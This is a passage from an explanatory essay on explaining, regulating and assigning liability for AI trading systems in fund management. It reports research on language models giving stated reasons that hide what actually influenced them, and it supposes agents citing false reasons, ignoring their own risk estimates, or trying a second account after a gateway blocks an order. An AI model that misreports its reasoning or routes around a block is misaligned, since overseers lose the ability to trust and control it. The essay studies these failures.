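Even for a forecast "with momentum alone", the model needs a figure for valuation. The software can use valuations from all the other shares, or only from shares with similar momentum. When the inputs are closely related, these two methods can give very different results.

In an extreme case, the model uses only momentum and forecasts 5%, but valuation always moves in step with momentum. If the software fills gaps from all shares, valuation alone produces a 0% forecast and momentum receives all 5 points. If it fills gaps from similar shares, valuation alone produces a 5% forecast, because momentum can be inferred from valuation. Each input then receives 2.5 points, even though the model doesn't use valuation. Filling gaps from all shares avoids this problem but can create impossible companies, such as one whose price has doubled and whose valuation is at a record low,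 and nobody knows whether the model's forecasts for those companies mean anything.

Retraining can also make explanations unstable. Suppose a model uses momentum over 11 months and over 12 months, which are almost the same number. In January it puts all the weight on the 12-month figure, which contributes 3 points to a forecast. After retraining in February, it puts all the weight on the 11-month figure. The forecast barely changes, but the manager sees a different main reason for it. The fund can mostly avoid this by reporting one total for related inputs, which would be 3 in both months. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list instability among the main limitations of these methods, along with the lack of any accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

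### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can explain a trade in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a table of contributions. But the model generates those sentences in the same way as the rest of its output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such reasoning can resemble a person's without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion.

Experiments support the warning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek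 R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such influences more often, but the fund would have to test that.

Suppose an agent's prompt reveals that the portfolio manager already likes the manufacturer. The agent may recommend the purchase for that reason but cite growing earnings instead. The manager would then mistake her own opinion for independent support. The agents that estimated how close they were to a forced closure and then ignored those estimates showed a related gap between what they wrote and what they did.

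The fund can test a stated reason by removing it from the prompt. If the agent buys in 18 of 20 runs with the earnings figure and in 17 of 20 without it, the figure made little difference. But this test can miss a reason that matters. If the prompt contains three pieces of good news, the agent might still buy when any one of them is removed, but not when all three are.

Another approach is to have a language model describe the SHAP values of a separate forecasting model. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) studies how faithful such descriptions are when the forecasting model stays fixed. The fund can check every sentence against a number, but even a perfect description would have all the limitations of the SHAP values.

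### Whether interpretable models perform worse

Rudin would avoid these problems by using only interpretable models for important decisions. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, she argues, it is wrong the other 10%, and users can't trust it. Even an explanation that reproduces every output may use different inputs from the model. At the fund, it might attribute forecasts to good news when the model uses momentum. Good news and momentum usually occur together, so the manager wouldn't notice the error until a share rose on a rumour instead.

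She also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more from understanding its models, because this helped it find errors in the data. In criminal justice, a model with three simple rules predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, a commercial product that requires more than 130 factors.

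A difference of 1% may not matter much for an electrical grid, but it is larger than the whole signal in return forecasting. Gu, Kelly and Xiu's best network explained 0.4% of the monthly variation in returns, compared with 0.16% for a linear model with three well-known inputs. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.06 and 0.04 between forecasts and returns. All else being equal, profits at a given level of risk grow in proportion to the correlation, so the network would earn about 58% more than the linear model before costs. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* also found that models built from many decision trees ranked shares better than linear models did.

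These results count against Rudin's claim in the field that matters to the fund, but simple linear models aren't the best interpretable models available. Explainable boosting machines add up a separate curve for each input, so the manager can see exactly how the forecast changes as momentum rises. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes their performance in general, not on share returns specifically, as comparable to that of leading boosting methods. A model with only one curve per input would miss the 2-point joint effect in the earlier example. Its designers can add terms for chosen pairs of inputs, but the manager then has more to read.

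*Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (Kim, Jeong and Jang, 2025) provides the best evidence for Rudin's view. A neural network first turns 114 facts about each company and 123 economic indicators into nine numbers that resemble stock analysts' consensus views, such as revisions to earnings forecasts. A linear formula then turns those numbers into a return forecast. The model explained 10.46% of the variation in annual returns on data it hadn't trained on, compared with 7.63% for a standard deep network. When the researchers made the model match the analysts' views more closely, the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on its forecasts rose from 1.10 to 1.44. Basing the forecasts on only nine meaningful numbers may have stopped the model from fitting noise.

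But a manager can follow only the second half of this model. On average, the nine numbers explain only 24% of the variation in the real consensus variables, so a number labelled "earnings revisions" may contain a lot besides earnings revisions. Even 30 years of results would give each Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 0.18, and the test period was shorter, so the improvement is less certain than it looks. The two portfolios probably overlap, though, which makes the comparison more precise.

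Other researchers argue that complexity itself helps. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, found that models with more parameters than observations beat simpler ones at timing the American share market. Some of these models turn a small set of inputs into thousands of new ones and train on only 12 months of data. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that with so little data the forecast becomes little more than a weighted average of the past 12 monthly returns. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) gives the simple strategy that Nagel linked to the model:

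forecast = (0.05 / σ²) × Σ (12 − k)/78 × R₍ₜ₋ₖ₎, for k = 0 to 11

R is the market's return in each month and σ² is the average variance of the 15 original inputs. The latest month has a weight of 12/78, or 15%, and the oldest has 1.3%. If Nagel is right, this one-line formula reproduces most of what the model does with thousands of parameters. Kelly and Malamud replied that strategies based on the volatility of the inputs describe the model more accurately. Experts who can rerun a published method as often as they like still disagree about what it does, so a busy portfolio manager shouldn't expect too much from a chart.

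Using fewer inputs doesn't necessarily help her either. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026), a model that selected a few inputs achieved a higher Sharpe ratio than one that used them all, but only when it had a very large number to choose from. If each selected input is an obscure combination of others, the shorter list is no easier to understand.

The fund could run an interpretable model alongside the opaque one and compare their returns, but the comparison may take decades. If the opaque model earns 2 points a year more and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 5 points, it takes 25 years for the average gap to equal two standard errors. Until then, the fund is choosing between a possible gain in returns and a model its staff can check now. For a gap this modest, the interpretable model seems the better default.

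### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation might make the manager more confident without improving her decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues asked about 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw the workings of a model with two inputs could predict its output better than other participants, but they were no better at following it when it was right. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

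*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations on tasks such as judging product reviews and answering logic questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve accuracy. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) found that even data scientists often trusted SHAP charts and similar tools too much, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

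In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that when people solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced overreliance if they made the answer much easier to check. This fits the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which reviewers blocked more bad actions when they saw the steps that led to them. A link to the loan agreement gives a manager more to check than a statement that momentum contributed 3 points.

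None of these experiments involved investors approving trades. CFA Institute names overreliance on explanations as a challenge for finance but did not measure it.

An explanation that makes the manager approve more of everything can still benefit the fund. Suppose explanations halve the share of good trades blocked by the reviewer who blocks half of the bad trades and 10% of the good ones. The fund then gains about $238 per proposal, but loses $20 for each percentage point by which her share of bad trades blocked falls. The explanations pay off as long as she still blocks at least 38% of the bad trades, which the fund can check by planting errors with and without explanations.

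### Whether a good record can replace an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A fund might likewise argue that it can rely on a model it doesn't understand if the model has a long enough record, conditions stay similar, and its failures can do only limited damage.

Execution algorithms have track records long enough to judge them by, but a forecasting model can need decades of results. An explanation of how the model works can make up for some of the missing years. In the earlier example, five in 100 models were good, and a model that passed a five-year test had about a 56% chance of being good. If the fund tests only models with a convincing economic reason behind them, and 30 in 100 of those are good, a model that passes has a 91% chance. This works only if good models are more likely than bad ones to have a convincing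 reason. If a researcher can invent a plausible story for any backtest, the chance stays at 56%.

Conditions can change. When Nagel applied the complex method to artificial data in which returns reversed instead of continuing, it still built a momentum strategy and did badly. Its good historical record had depended on momentum having worked, which nobody could have learned from the record alone. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that simpler models are less vulnerable to changing conditions because they need less old data. Its method adjusts a model's complexity and the length of its training data together. Over three decades, this improved a measure of forecast accuracy for American industry portfolios by 14% relative to standard alternatives, with large gains in recessions. *Algometrics* (2026) points out that a successful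 model can also change its own conditions, since its signals may lose value once others imitate them.

A fund that plans to stop using a model when its results get worse would need years to detect a loss of skill from returns alone. If the fund knows that the model depends on momentum, it can also check whether rising shares across the market have kept rising, and treat it as a warning if they haven't.

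Limiting the damage from failures is easier, since the fund can confine a model to a small account. That limit covers only one model, though. If the fund gives $40 million each to ten opaque models and all ten depend on momentum, it has bet $400 million, a fifth of its assets, on momentum without anyone deciding to. To guard against this, the fund needs to measure its total risk better. Explanations of the models aren't essential, because the risk officer can discover the shared bet by comparing the models' holdings and returns.

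Defenders of opaque models also point out that human managers' reasons are often unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the right, yet none mentioned its position as a reason. Professional investors can also be unaware of what drives their choices. In *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio, Imas and Schmidt (2023) studied institutional portfolios averaging $573 million. The managers showed skill in buying, but they would have done better by choosing which shares to sell at random. They were especially likely to sell shares with extreme past returns, good or bad.

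This reply is a good reason not to demand more from a model's explanation than from a manager's, but it doesn't make an unexplained model safe, because accepting a manager's unreliable reasons may also be a mistake. A better argument for models is that a fund can test them in ways it could never test a person. It can run the same forecast a thousand times with one input changed, or replay the crash of 2008 with different interest rates. These tests can replace much of what a manager would want from an explanation, but only for conditions that someone thought to try.

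### What the BIS and CFA Institute propose

Pérez-Cruz and his colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The paper gives their own views, not the official position of the BIS. They want regulators to acknowledge that explanation and performance can conflict. Under their proposal, firms would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. For important decisions, firms would need either an interpretable model or after-the-fact explanation methods that are informative enough.

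They would also let firms use some models that fall short of the standard, if the shortfall is limited and the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. These firms would need safeguards such as repeated stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. Many bankers would go further. IT-Online reports that 63% of 300 banking leaders would use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one.

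If regulators applied this test to market decisions, an execution algorithm with a large enough advantage could pass within months, but a forecasting model could almost never pass. The test would therefore permit opaque models roughly where their track records are informative.

Supervisors also need their own way to check what firms tell them. In Project Noor, the BIS is developing a prototype that would let them examine a firm's model independently. It would use after-the-fact methods to show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision was to change. The project's partners include the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's FCA. The Standard's *HKMA launches agentic finance panel and AI project Noor* also lists the Saudi Central Bank as a partner and reports that the prototype is due early next year. According to BIS's *Project Noor* (2025), firms remain responsible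 for explaining their models, and the project will not set standards.

Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* describes Noor as a project about consumer banking, and Noor's examples are mortgages, card limits and fraud alerts. A rejected borrower can use an explanation to correct a mistake in her file or reduce her debt. The fund can't use one to change what the market does, so it cares more about whether the forecast is right. Noor's tools might still help a supervisor find a trading model that depends on a single input, but like any other after-the-fact method, they would have problems with correlated inputs.

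CFA Institute, the association of investment professionals, considers explanations vital in finance but wants human judgment to remain part of the process. It also discusses "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against competing hypotheses instead of recommending a decision. At the fund, such a system would show the manager the manufacturer's growing earnings alongside the loan due next year and leave the conclusion to her. She could check the evidence, though the choice of what to show could still steer her.

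The BIS is running a separate project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, *Project Logos* (2026), which aims to let central banks watch language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Researchers can change the news or the prices and see what the agents buy, without relying on the reasons the agents give.

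## Who answers for an AI system's trades

An AI system cannot pay a fine or lose a licence, so when it makes a harmful trade, courts and regulators look for a person or company to hold responsible. If they find none, the client bears the loss.

Suppose the fund lets an AI agent buy shares within set limits while a trader watches. The firm that runs the fund has promised investors not to buy shares in companies that must repay a large loan within a year. The agent misreads the manufacturer's accounts, concludes that no loan is due before 2030, and buys one million shares for $50 million. A loan is actually due in eight months. The manufacturer fails to refinance it, the shares drop 20%, and the fund loses $10 million.

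The loss alone proves little, because careful investors also buy shares that fall. The broken promise gives the investors a much stronger claim. Without it, they would have to show that the firm chose, tested or supervised the agent carelessly. The table shows roughly what each party's legal position would be in Britain.

| Who | Duty | What the other side has to prove | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
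| Trader who watched the agent | Due skill, care and diligence | Her own conduct fell below a reasonable standard | A fine or a ban, and her job |
| Supervisor who approved its use | The same, in testing and approving it | The same | The same |
| Senior manager | Reasonable steps to prevent breaches in her area | The firm broke a rule, she ran that area, and she didn't take those steps | A fine or a ban |
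| Firm | Keep its promises and run adequate controls | The breach itself, even if no individual was at fault | Compensation, an unlimited fine, limits on its licence |
| Vendor of the agent | Whatever the contract promises | A broken promise caused the loss | Damages, often up to a cap |
| Investors | None for this trade | To recover money, they must prove a breach of contract or negligence by the firm | Their share of the $10 million |

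### Traders, supervisors and senior managers

The trader's responsibility depends on what she could see. If her screen showed only a new order for 5,000 shares every 90 seconds, she could hardly have discovered the loan. But the FCA would have a case against her if she closed a warning about the company's debts without reading it.

In Britain, anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm, or a material change to one, holds a "certification function", and the firm must certify each year that this person is fit for the job. American brokers have a comparable duty under Rule 3110 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. They must have a supervisory system, written procedures and a named supervisor for each registered employee. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing a broker's trading algorithm to register as securities traders. It has said that its rules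 apply to AI as they do to any other technology, but they do not cover hedge funds.

Above the supervisor, Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives responsible for parts of the business. The regulator must prove all three points in the table. Identifying the responsible manager can be hard. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms don't need a dedicated senior manager for AI, so the focus often falls on the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology. At a large firm, she and the head of trading could each argue that the other was responsible for the agent. A smaller asset manager doesn't need anyone in the operations role, so its chief executive would probably be responsible.

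To set an individual's fine, the FCA starts with up to 40% of what the person earned from the job during the breach, then adjusts the figure. For a manager who earned £500,000 in that period, a moderately serious breach would mean a starting figure of 20%, or £100,000, though a ban from the industry could cost her far more.

A case that did not involve AI gives an idea of what "reasonable steps" can mean. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed badly. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready. TSB itself paid £48.65 million. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that a trading agent can read loan agreements would be taking a similar risk.

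The FCA's most detailed statement about AI came on 19 October 2026, when it published examples of good and poor practice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the publication has 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for AI risks in their areas from the design stage onward. They don't need to master the technical detail, but they must understand enough to challenge the people who do. The FCA also found firms that had deployed AI before organising its governance. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that when problems appeared, these firms had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions.

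Some in the industry argue that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA thinks the expectation is reasonable. It is easier to defend if understanding a system means knowing what the agent is allowed to do, how often it has misread accounts in tests and what stops it when it misreads one, since a manager can learn all of this without knowing how a neural network works.

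In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the October findings reveal little about what the FCA expects, and this complaint is harder to answer. The fund's manager can learn from the findings that she should test the agent before deployment, but not whether 100 test purchases are enough. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July, left the senior managers regime unchanged, though A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) predicts that the regulator will clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) says enforcement is likely to come from breaches of existing obligations, such as poor governance. Managers would probably learn more from an enforcement case than from another set of examples.

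### The firm and the Two Sigma order

Under federal law, an American investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must act with care and put their interests ahead of its own. The SEC can enforce this duty by proving negligence, without proving that anyone meant to cheat. Clients generally can't sue for damages under that law, so they rely on their contracts and on state law.

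In January 2025, the SEC applied these duties to Two Sigma, a large American hedge fund firm whose models choose most of its investments. Employees knew by March 2019 that too many people could change the settings of models in use, but the firm didn't fix this until August 2023. Between late 2021 and 2023, one researcher changed the settings of more than a dozen models without authorisation, which led to trades the firm would not otherwise have made. Some funds earned over $400 million more as a result, and others earned $165 million less.

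Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to a $90 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. Its clients as a group had gained from the changes, but an adviser owes a duty to each client and can't offset one client's loss with another's gain. The SEC faulted the firm for not fixing a known weakness and for failing to supervise the researcher. Prosecutors charged him with fraud in September 2025, alleging that he had made the changes to increase his pay.

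The order is a useful precedent for AI because the SEC looked at who could change the models and what the firm knew about the problem, and didn't need to examine any individual trade. The failure-to-supervise part of the case would be harder to apply to AI, though, because the American law concerns violations by another person, and an AI agent isn't a person. If nobody had tampered with the hypothetical fund's agent and it still broke the promise about loans, the SEC would probably have to accuse the firm of its own negligence or of lacking adequate written procedures.

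### European and Indian rules

RTS 6, the EU rule on algorithmic trading, also holds the firm that deploys an algorithm responsible for it. Someone designated by the firm's senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for complying with the rule. Under EU law, the maximum fine that national regulators can impose for a serious breach must be at least €5 million or 10% of yearly turnover for a firm, and at least €5 million for an individual.

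The EU's AI Act adds little regulation of trading. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not buying and selling securities. The act requires developers of general-purpose models, including the developer of the model inside the fund's agent, to keep technical documentation and give some information to businesses that build on their models. The fund can use that information in its own tests, but the act doesn't give it a right to compensation for a bad trade.

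In its 2025 rules for retail investors, India's securities regulator, SEBI, defines a white-box algorithm as one whose logic is disclosed and repeatable, and a black-box algorithm as one whose logic the user doesn't know. The provider of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on each algorithm, and register it again if the logic changes. The broker acts as the principal and the provider as its agent, so an investor with a complaint can go to the broker.

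The Indian approach makes a regulated person responsible for every black-box system, which the British approach doesn't guarantee. But it's hard to apply to a language model, whose behaviour can change when the prompt or the news changes. If every such change counted as new logic, the provider would have to re-register constantly, but if only changes to the software counted, investors might learn little from the research report about what the agent will buy next.

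### What a vendor's contract covers

Suppose the firm rents the agent for $200,000 a year and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. Even if the firm proves that the vendor broke a promise, it recovers at most 2% of the $10 million loss. It may also fail to prove this, because a vendor that promises only to provide the service "with reasonable care" has not promised that the agent will read every loan date correctly.

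The FCA found firms that had accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. National Law Review also describes a firm that had to redesign its product when the model it relied on was retired. Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* (2026) reports a warning that asset managers and other buy-side firms create a concentration of risk by relying on outside providers.

A higher damages cap would help, but the vendor would charge for it, and a small vendor may not have $10 million anyway. Negotiating for information would cost the firm less. According to Mondaq, the FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating for notice of model changes. The firm could also ask to keep the old version until it has tested the new one, and to receive the full input and output behind each order. Without those records, the firm may never find out whether the vendor's model misread the accounts or the firm's own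 software supplied the wrong page.

A vendor may also need its own authorisation. In November 2026, the FCA warned that a business cannot avoid this requirement by calling itself a technology provider, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Whether the requirement applies depends on what the vendor's agents do. A vendor that only licenses software to the fund's manager probably remains unregulated, but one whose agent gives investment advice to the public may need authorisation.

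### Tyndaris and the client's claim

Investors who lose money on an AI system's trades have to find something that a person said or did wrong. The best-known attempt is the dispute between the investment manager Tyndaris and VWM, a Hong Kong businessman's company. Tyndaris managed VWM's account using K1, a computer system that read news and social media to predict the direction of American share futures. Live trading began in late 2017. The account lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018, and VWM soon stopped the trading.

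Tyndaris sued in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, saying that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do and how well it had been tested. VWM's lawyers argued that a system as sophisticated as Tyndaris had described would not have placed the order that caused the February loss. Tyndaris denied misleading anyone. The parties settled before trial, so no court ruled on the claims.

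VWM's case was about the sales pitch, so VWM would have had to prove that Tyndaris made a false statement, that VWM relied on it and that this caused the loss. The last point is the hardest, because a court would have had to work out how a better version of K1 would have traded that day. The hypothetical fund's investors have an easier task, because they can compare the promise about loans with the manufacturer's accounts. A claim that a system is "sophisticated" is very hard to disprove, so clients who want protection from an AI manager should ask for promises they can check, such as limits on leverage or a ban on certain holdings.

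### Quoine and whose knowledge counts

The other party to a trade may also have a claim. On 19 April 2017, a program run by B2C2, a cryptocurrency trading company, sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin on an exchange run by Quoine. At the normal rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. An error Quoine made while updating its systems had left the exchange with almost no orders. B2C2's programmer had set the program to quote 10 bitcoin per ether if there were too few orders to work out a price. Quoine's software, which was automatically closing some customers' borrowed positions, bought the ether at that price on their behalf. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

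Quoine argued, among other defences, that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 couldn't keep a bargain it knew to be mistaken. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Four of the five judges held Quoine liable for reversing them, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have let the reversal stand because any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

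The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to exploit this. The court considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform worked, which Asia Law Network explains is different from a mistake about the terms of the trade. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) notes that the court upheld the lower court's decision only in part. B2C2 won on breach of contract but lost its claim that Quoine had held the cryptocurrency in trust.

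The programmer's knowledge was a workable test because B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers what happens to the doctrine when a system isn't deterministic and no human is in the loop. Suppose the fund's agent finds a bond on offer at a tenth of its value, writes "this price is almost certainly an error" in its log, and buys. Nobody wrote a rule about that bond, so the programmer knew nothing about the error. The Quoine ruling doesn't settle whether a court should treat the log as the firm's knowledge or ignore it.

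If a manager reads the log and then approves the purchase, the seller has a much better chance of undoing the trade, because the manager knew about the likely error before the contract was formed. The ruling doesn't bind courts outside Singapore, though, and stock exchanges have their own procedures for cancelling trades made in obvious error.

### Showing what an agent may do

A broker that receives an order from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what it may buy. The FCA plans to work with the industry, other regulators and AI laboratories on a framework for agentic finance. According to Legal 500, the framework would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Mondaq suggests it might become an industry standard endorsed by the FCA, but the regulator has given no details.

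For the hypothetical fund, the framework might require a digital certificate with each order. The certificate could name the firm and the supervisor who approved the agent, list a maximum position of $10 million and expire at the end of the month. The broker's software would reject the $50 million purchase, and the fund couldn't later claim that the agent had acted for somebody else. EU transaction reports already include a field for the person or algorithm within a firm that made the investment decision. Entering an algorithm's identification code in that field helps a regulator trace the trade, but the firm remains responsible for the trade.

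The expectations that the FCA published in November 2026 as *Our approach to Agentic AI* are mainly about agents that serve consumers. The Paypers reports that firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. A broker that skips these checks could face a dispute with a customer who says he never authorised a trade. The FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. If an agent tried to use a second account after the gateway blocked its order, the attempt might count as a near miss even if it failed.

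### Blame inside the firm

Keynes observed in 1936 that failing conventionally is better for an investor's reputation than succeeding unconventionally. A manager who delegates to an AI system may face the same problem. Suppose she and the model each have a 10% chance of a terrible year. After such a year, she has a 20% chance of losing her job if she made the decisions herself, and a 50% chance if the model made them. If losing the job would cost her $2 million, delegating costs her an extra $60,000 a year on average.

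If using an AI model costs a fund manager $60,000 a year and her bonus is 1% of the fund's gains, the model has to earn the fund an extra $6 million a year before she breaks even. She would have good reason to turn down a model that earned her clients an extra $5 million, though to others her refusal would look like distrust of the model.

These numbers are invented, and the evidence about real blame is mixed. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in cases where a doctor had received AI advice and the patient came to harm. They judged doctors who followed advice to give standard treatment more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice offered no similar protection. Following AI advice can therefore protect a person from blame, at least when the advice is ordinary. If most funds came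 to use forecasting models, a manager who ignored hers might be the one who had to justify her decision.

The firm can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand what counts as failure. If it gives a model $40 million to trade and records that a $4 million shortfall in a year would be normal, the manager can point to that record when such a shortfall occurs. She should still answer for a shortfall caused by skipping the tests.

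A reviewer who approves an AI system's trades can be blamed for something she couldn't control. If she approves 300 trades in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, which isn't enough to read a set of accounts. But her name is on the record of every trade. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Experiments support the idea. Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human driver and a semi-automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more than the car.

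British law should treat the reviewer more fairly than her employer might, because the regulator has to show that she fell below a reasonable standard for someone in her position. The manager who gave her 300 approvals a day would be easier to fault. The FCA seems aware that human review can fail in this way. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that such review can create a false sense of comfort and become a box-ticking exercise.

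### Approval of each trade or responsibility for deployment

Some people argue that nobody can be responsible for a trade unless a person approved it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a general version of this argument in 2004. If a machine learns its own behaviour, its makers can't fully predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame. Approval would close this "responsibility gap", because someone would have considered the trade and agreed to it.

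Actual cases don't fit well with the argument that responsibility depends on approval. Nobody approved Knight Capital's four million trades, but the SEC penalised the firm for inadequate controls. At Citigroup a trader did approve the $196 billion of orders, and regulators fined the firm for letting them through. Employers also answer for what their staff do as part of their jobs, even if they never see the individual decisions.

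The alternative is to hold people responsible for the decision to deploy the system. Matthias's point about prediction is weaker here, because the supervisor doesn't need to foresee the exact error. She couldn't have known that the agent would get this manufacturer's loan wrong, but anyone who deploys a language model to read accounts should expect it to misread some of them. It is fair to ask how often it misread accounts in tests, and why it could put $50 million into one company without a second check of the loan date.

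Holding people responsible for deploying an agent has its own weaknesses. An agent approved in March may run on a different model by September, so the approval has to lapse whenever the system changes materially. That is hard to arrange if the vendor doesn't announce its updates. Several people usually share the decision to deploy, which is a good reason to name one of them in advance as the person responsible.

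Offences that require intent are a bigger difficulty. In 2015, an American jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for a program that worked like a decoy. If a trading model learned the same tactic by itself, there would be no such request and perhaps no intent to prove. EU and British regulators, however, can treat orders that give a misleading signal as market abuse without proving intent, and a firm anywhere may have to answer for failing to notice what its model was doing. Requiring a person to approve each order wouldn't help much, because an honest reviewer shown one order for 5,000 shares can't see that the model will cancel it.

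The better rule is probably to hold people responsible for what they could control. For small orders, that means the supervisor who deployed the program and set its limits. For the $50 million purchase, responsibility depends on how the fund arranged the work. If the agent bought the shares by itself, the supervisor is the most responsible. If the firm had sent the proposal to the portfolio manager with a link to the accounts and an afternoon to read them, and she had approved it without looking, much of the fault would be hers.

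## What happens when many firms delegate at once

A supervisor who deploys an agent controls its tests and limits but not what other firms' agents do. If fifty funds run well-tested agents and all of them sell the same shares one afternoon, the price can collapse even if every order passes every check.

### How correlation adds up

Suppose N firms each place one order a day in the same share, sometimes buying and sometimes selling. Each order has variance σ², and any two firms' orders have correlation ρ. The total contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so its variance is

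Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If 50 firms' orders each have a standard deviation of $10 million and are uncorrelated, most purchases and sales cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of about $71 million. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about $280 million, or about four times as large, even though no firm has increased its orders. If price impact is proportional to total flow, the resulting price swings are also about four times as large. If the square-root law holds for total flow instead, they are about twice as large.

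A correlation of only 0.02 between firms' daily orders roughly doubles the variance of the fifty firms' total, compared with independent orders. Two firms comparing their daily orders would need about 10,000 trading days, or 40 years, to distinguish a correlation that small from zero at two standard errors. An authority that saw all fifty firms' orders could compare the variance of the total with the sum of the individual variances, and would usually notice the doubling within about 30 days. But a correlation measured in calm months may not predict the correlation in a crisis, when many firms respond to the same losses.

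### Where the correlation comes from

Firms may use the same model. When it launched Project Logos, the BIS warned that shared AI infrastructure, such as language models, could make decisions across the financial sector more alike. This can happen even if the model is as erratic as those in Wang's repeated runs, because random differences between firms mostly cancel out while a shared tendency adds up. Suppose some news makes each firm's agent 60% likely to buy, and other news makes it 60% likely to sell. A firm that replayed one decision 20 times and got 12 purchases couldn't distinguish the agent's choices from coin tosses. Across 50 firms, this slight tendency gives the orders a correlation of 0.04 and makes typical swings in total flow 72% larger than if the orders were independent.

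Firms can also end up with similar models without copying each other. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) suggested that firms may rely more directly on AI for trading if it begins to outperform traditional models in testing, and that this could increase the risk of correlated behaviour. If those firms test on the same price history, many will probably pick models that exploit the same patterns. For example, research teams that independently discover momentum will buy many of the same shares.

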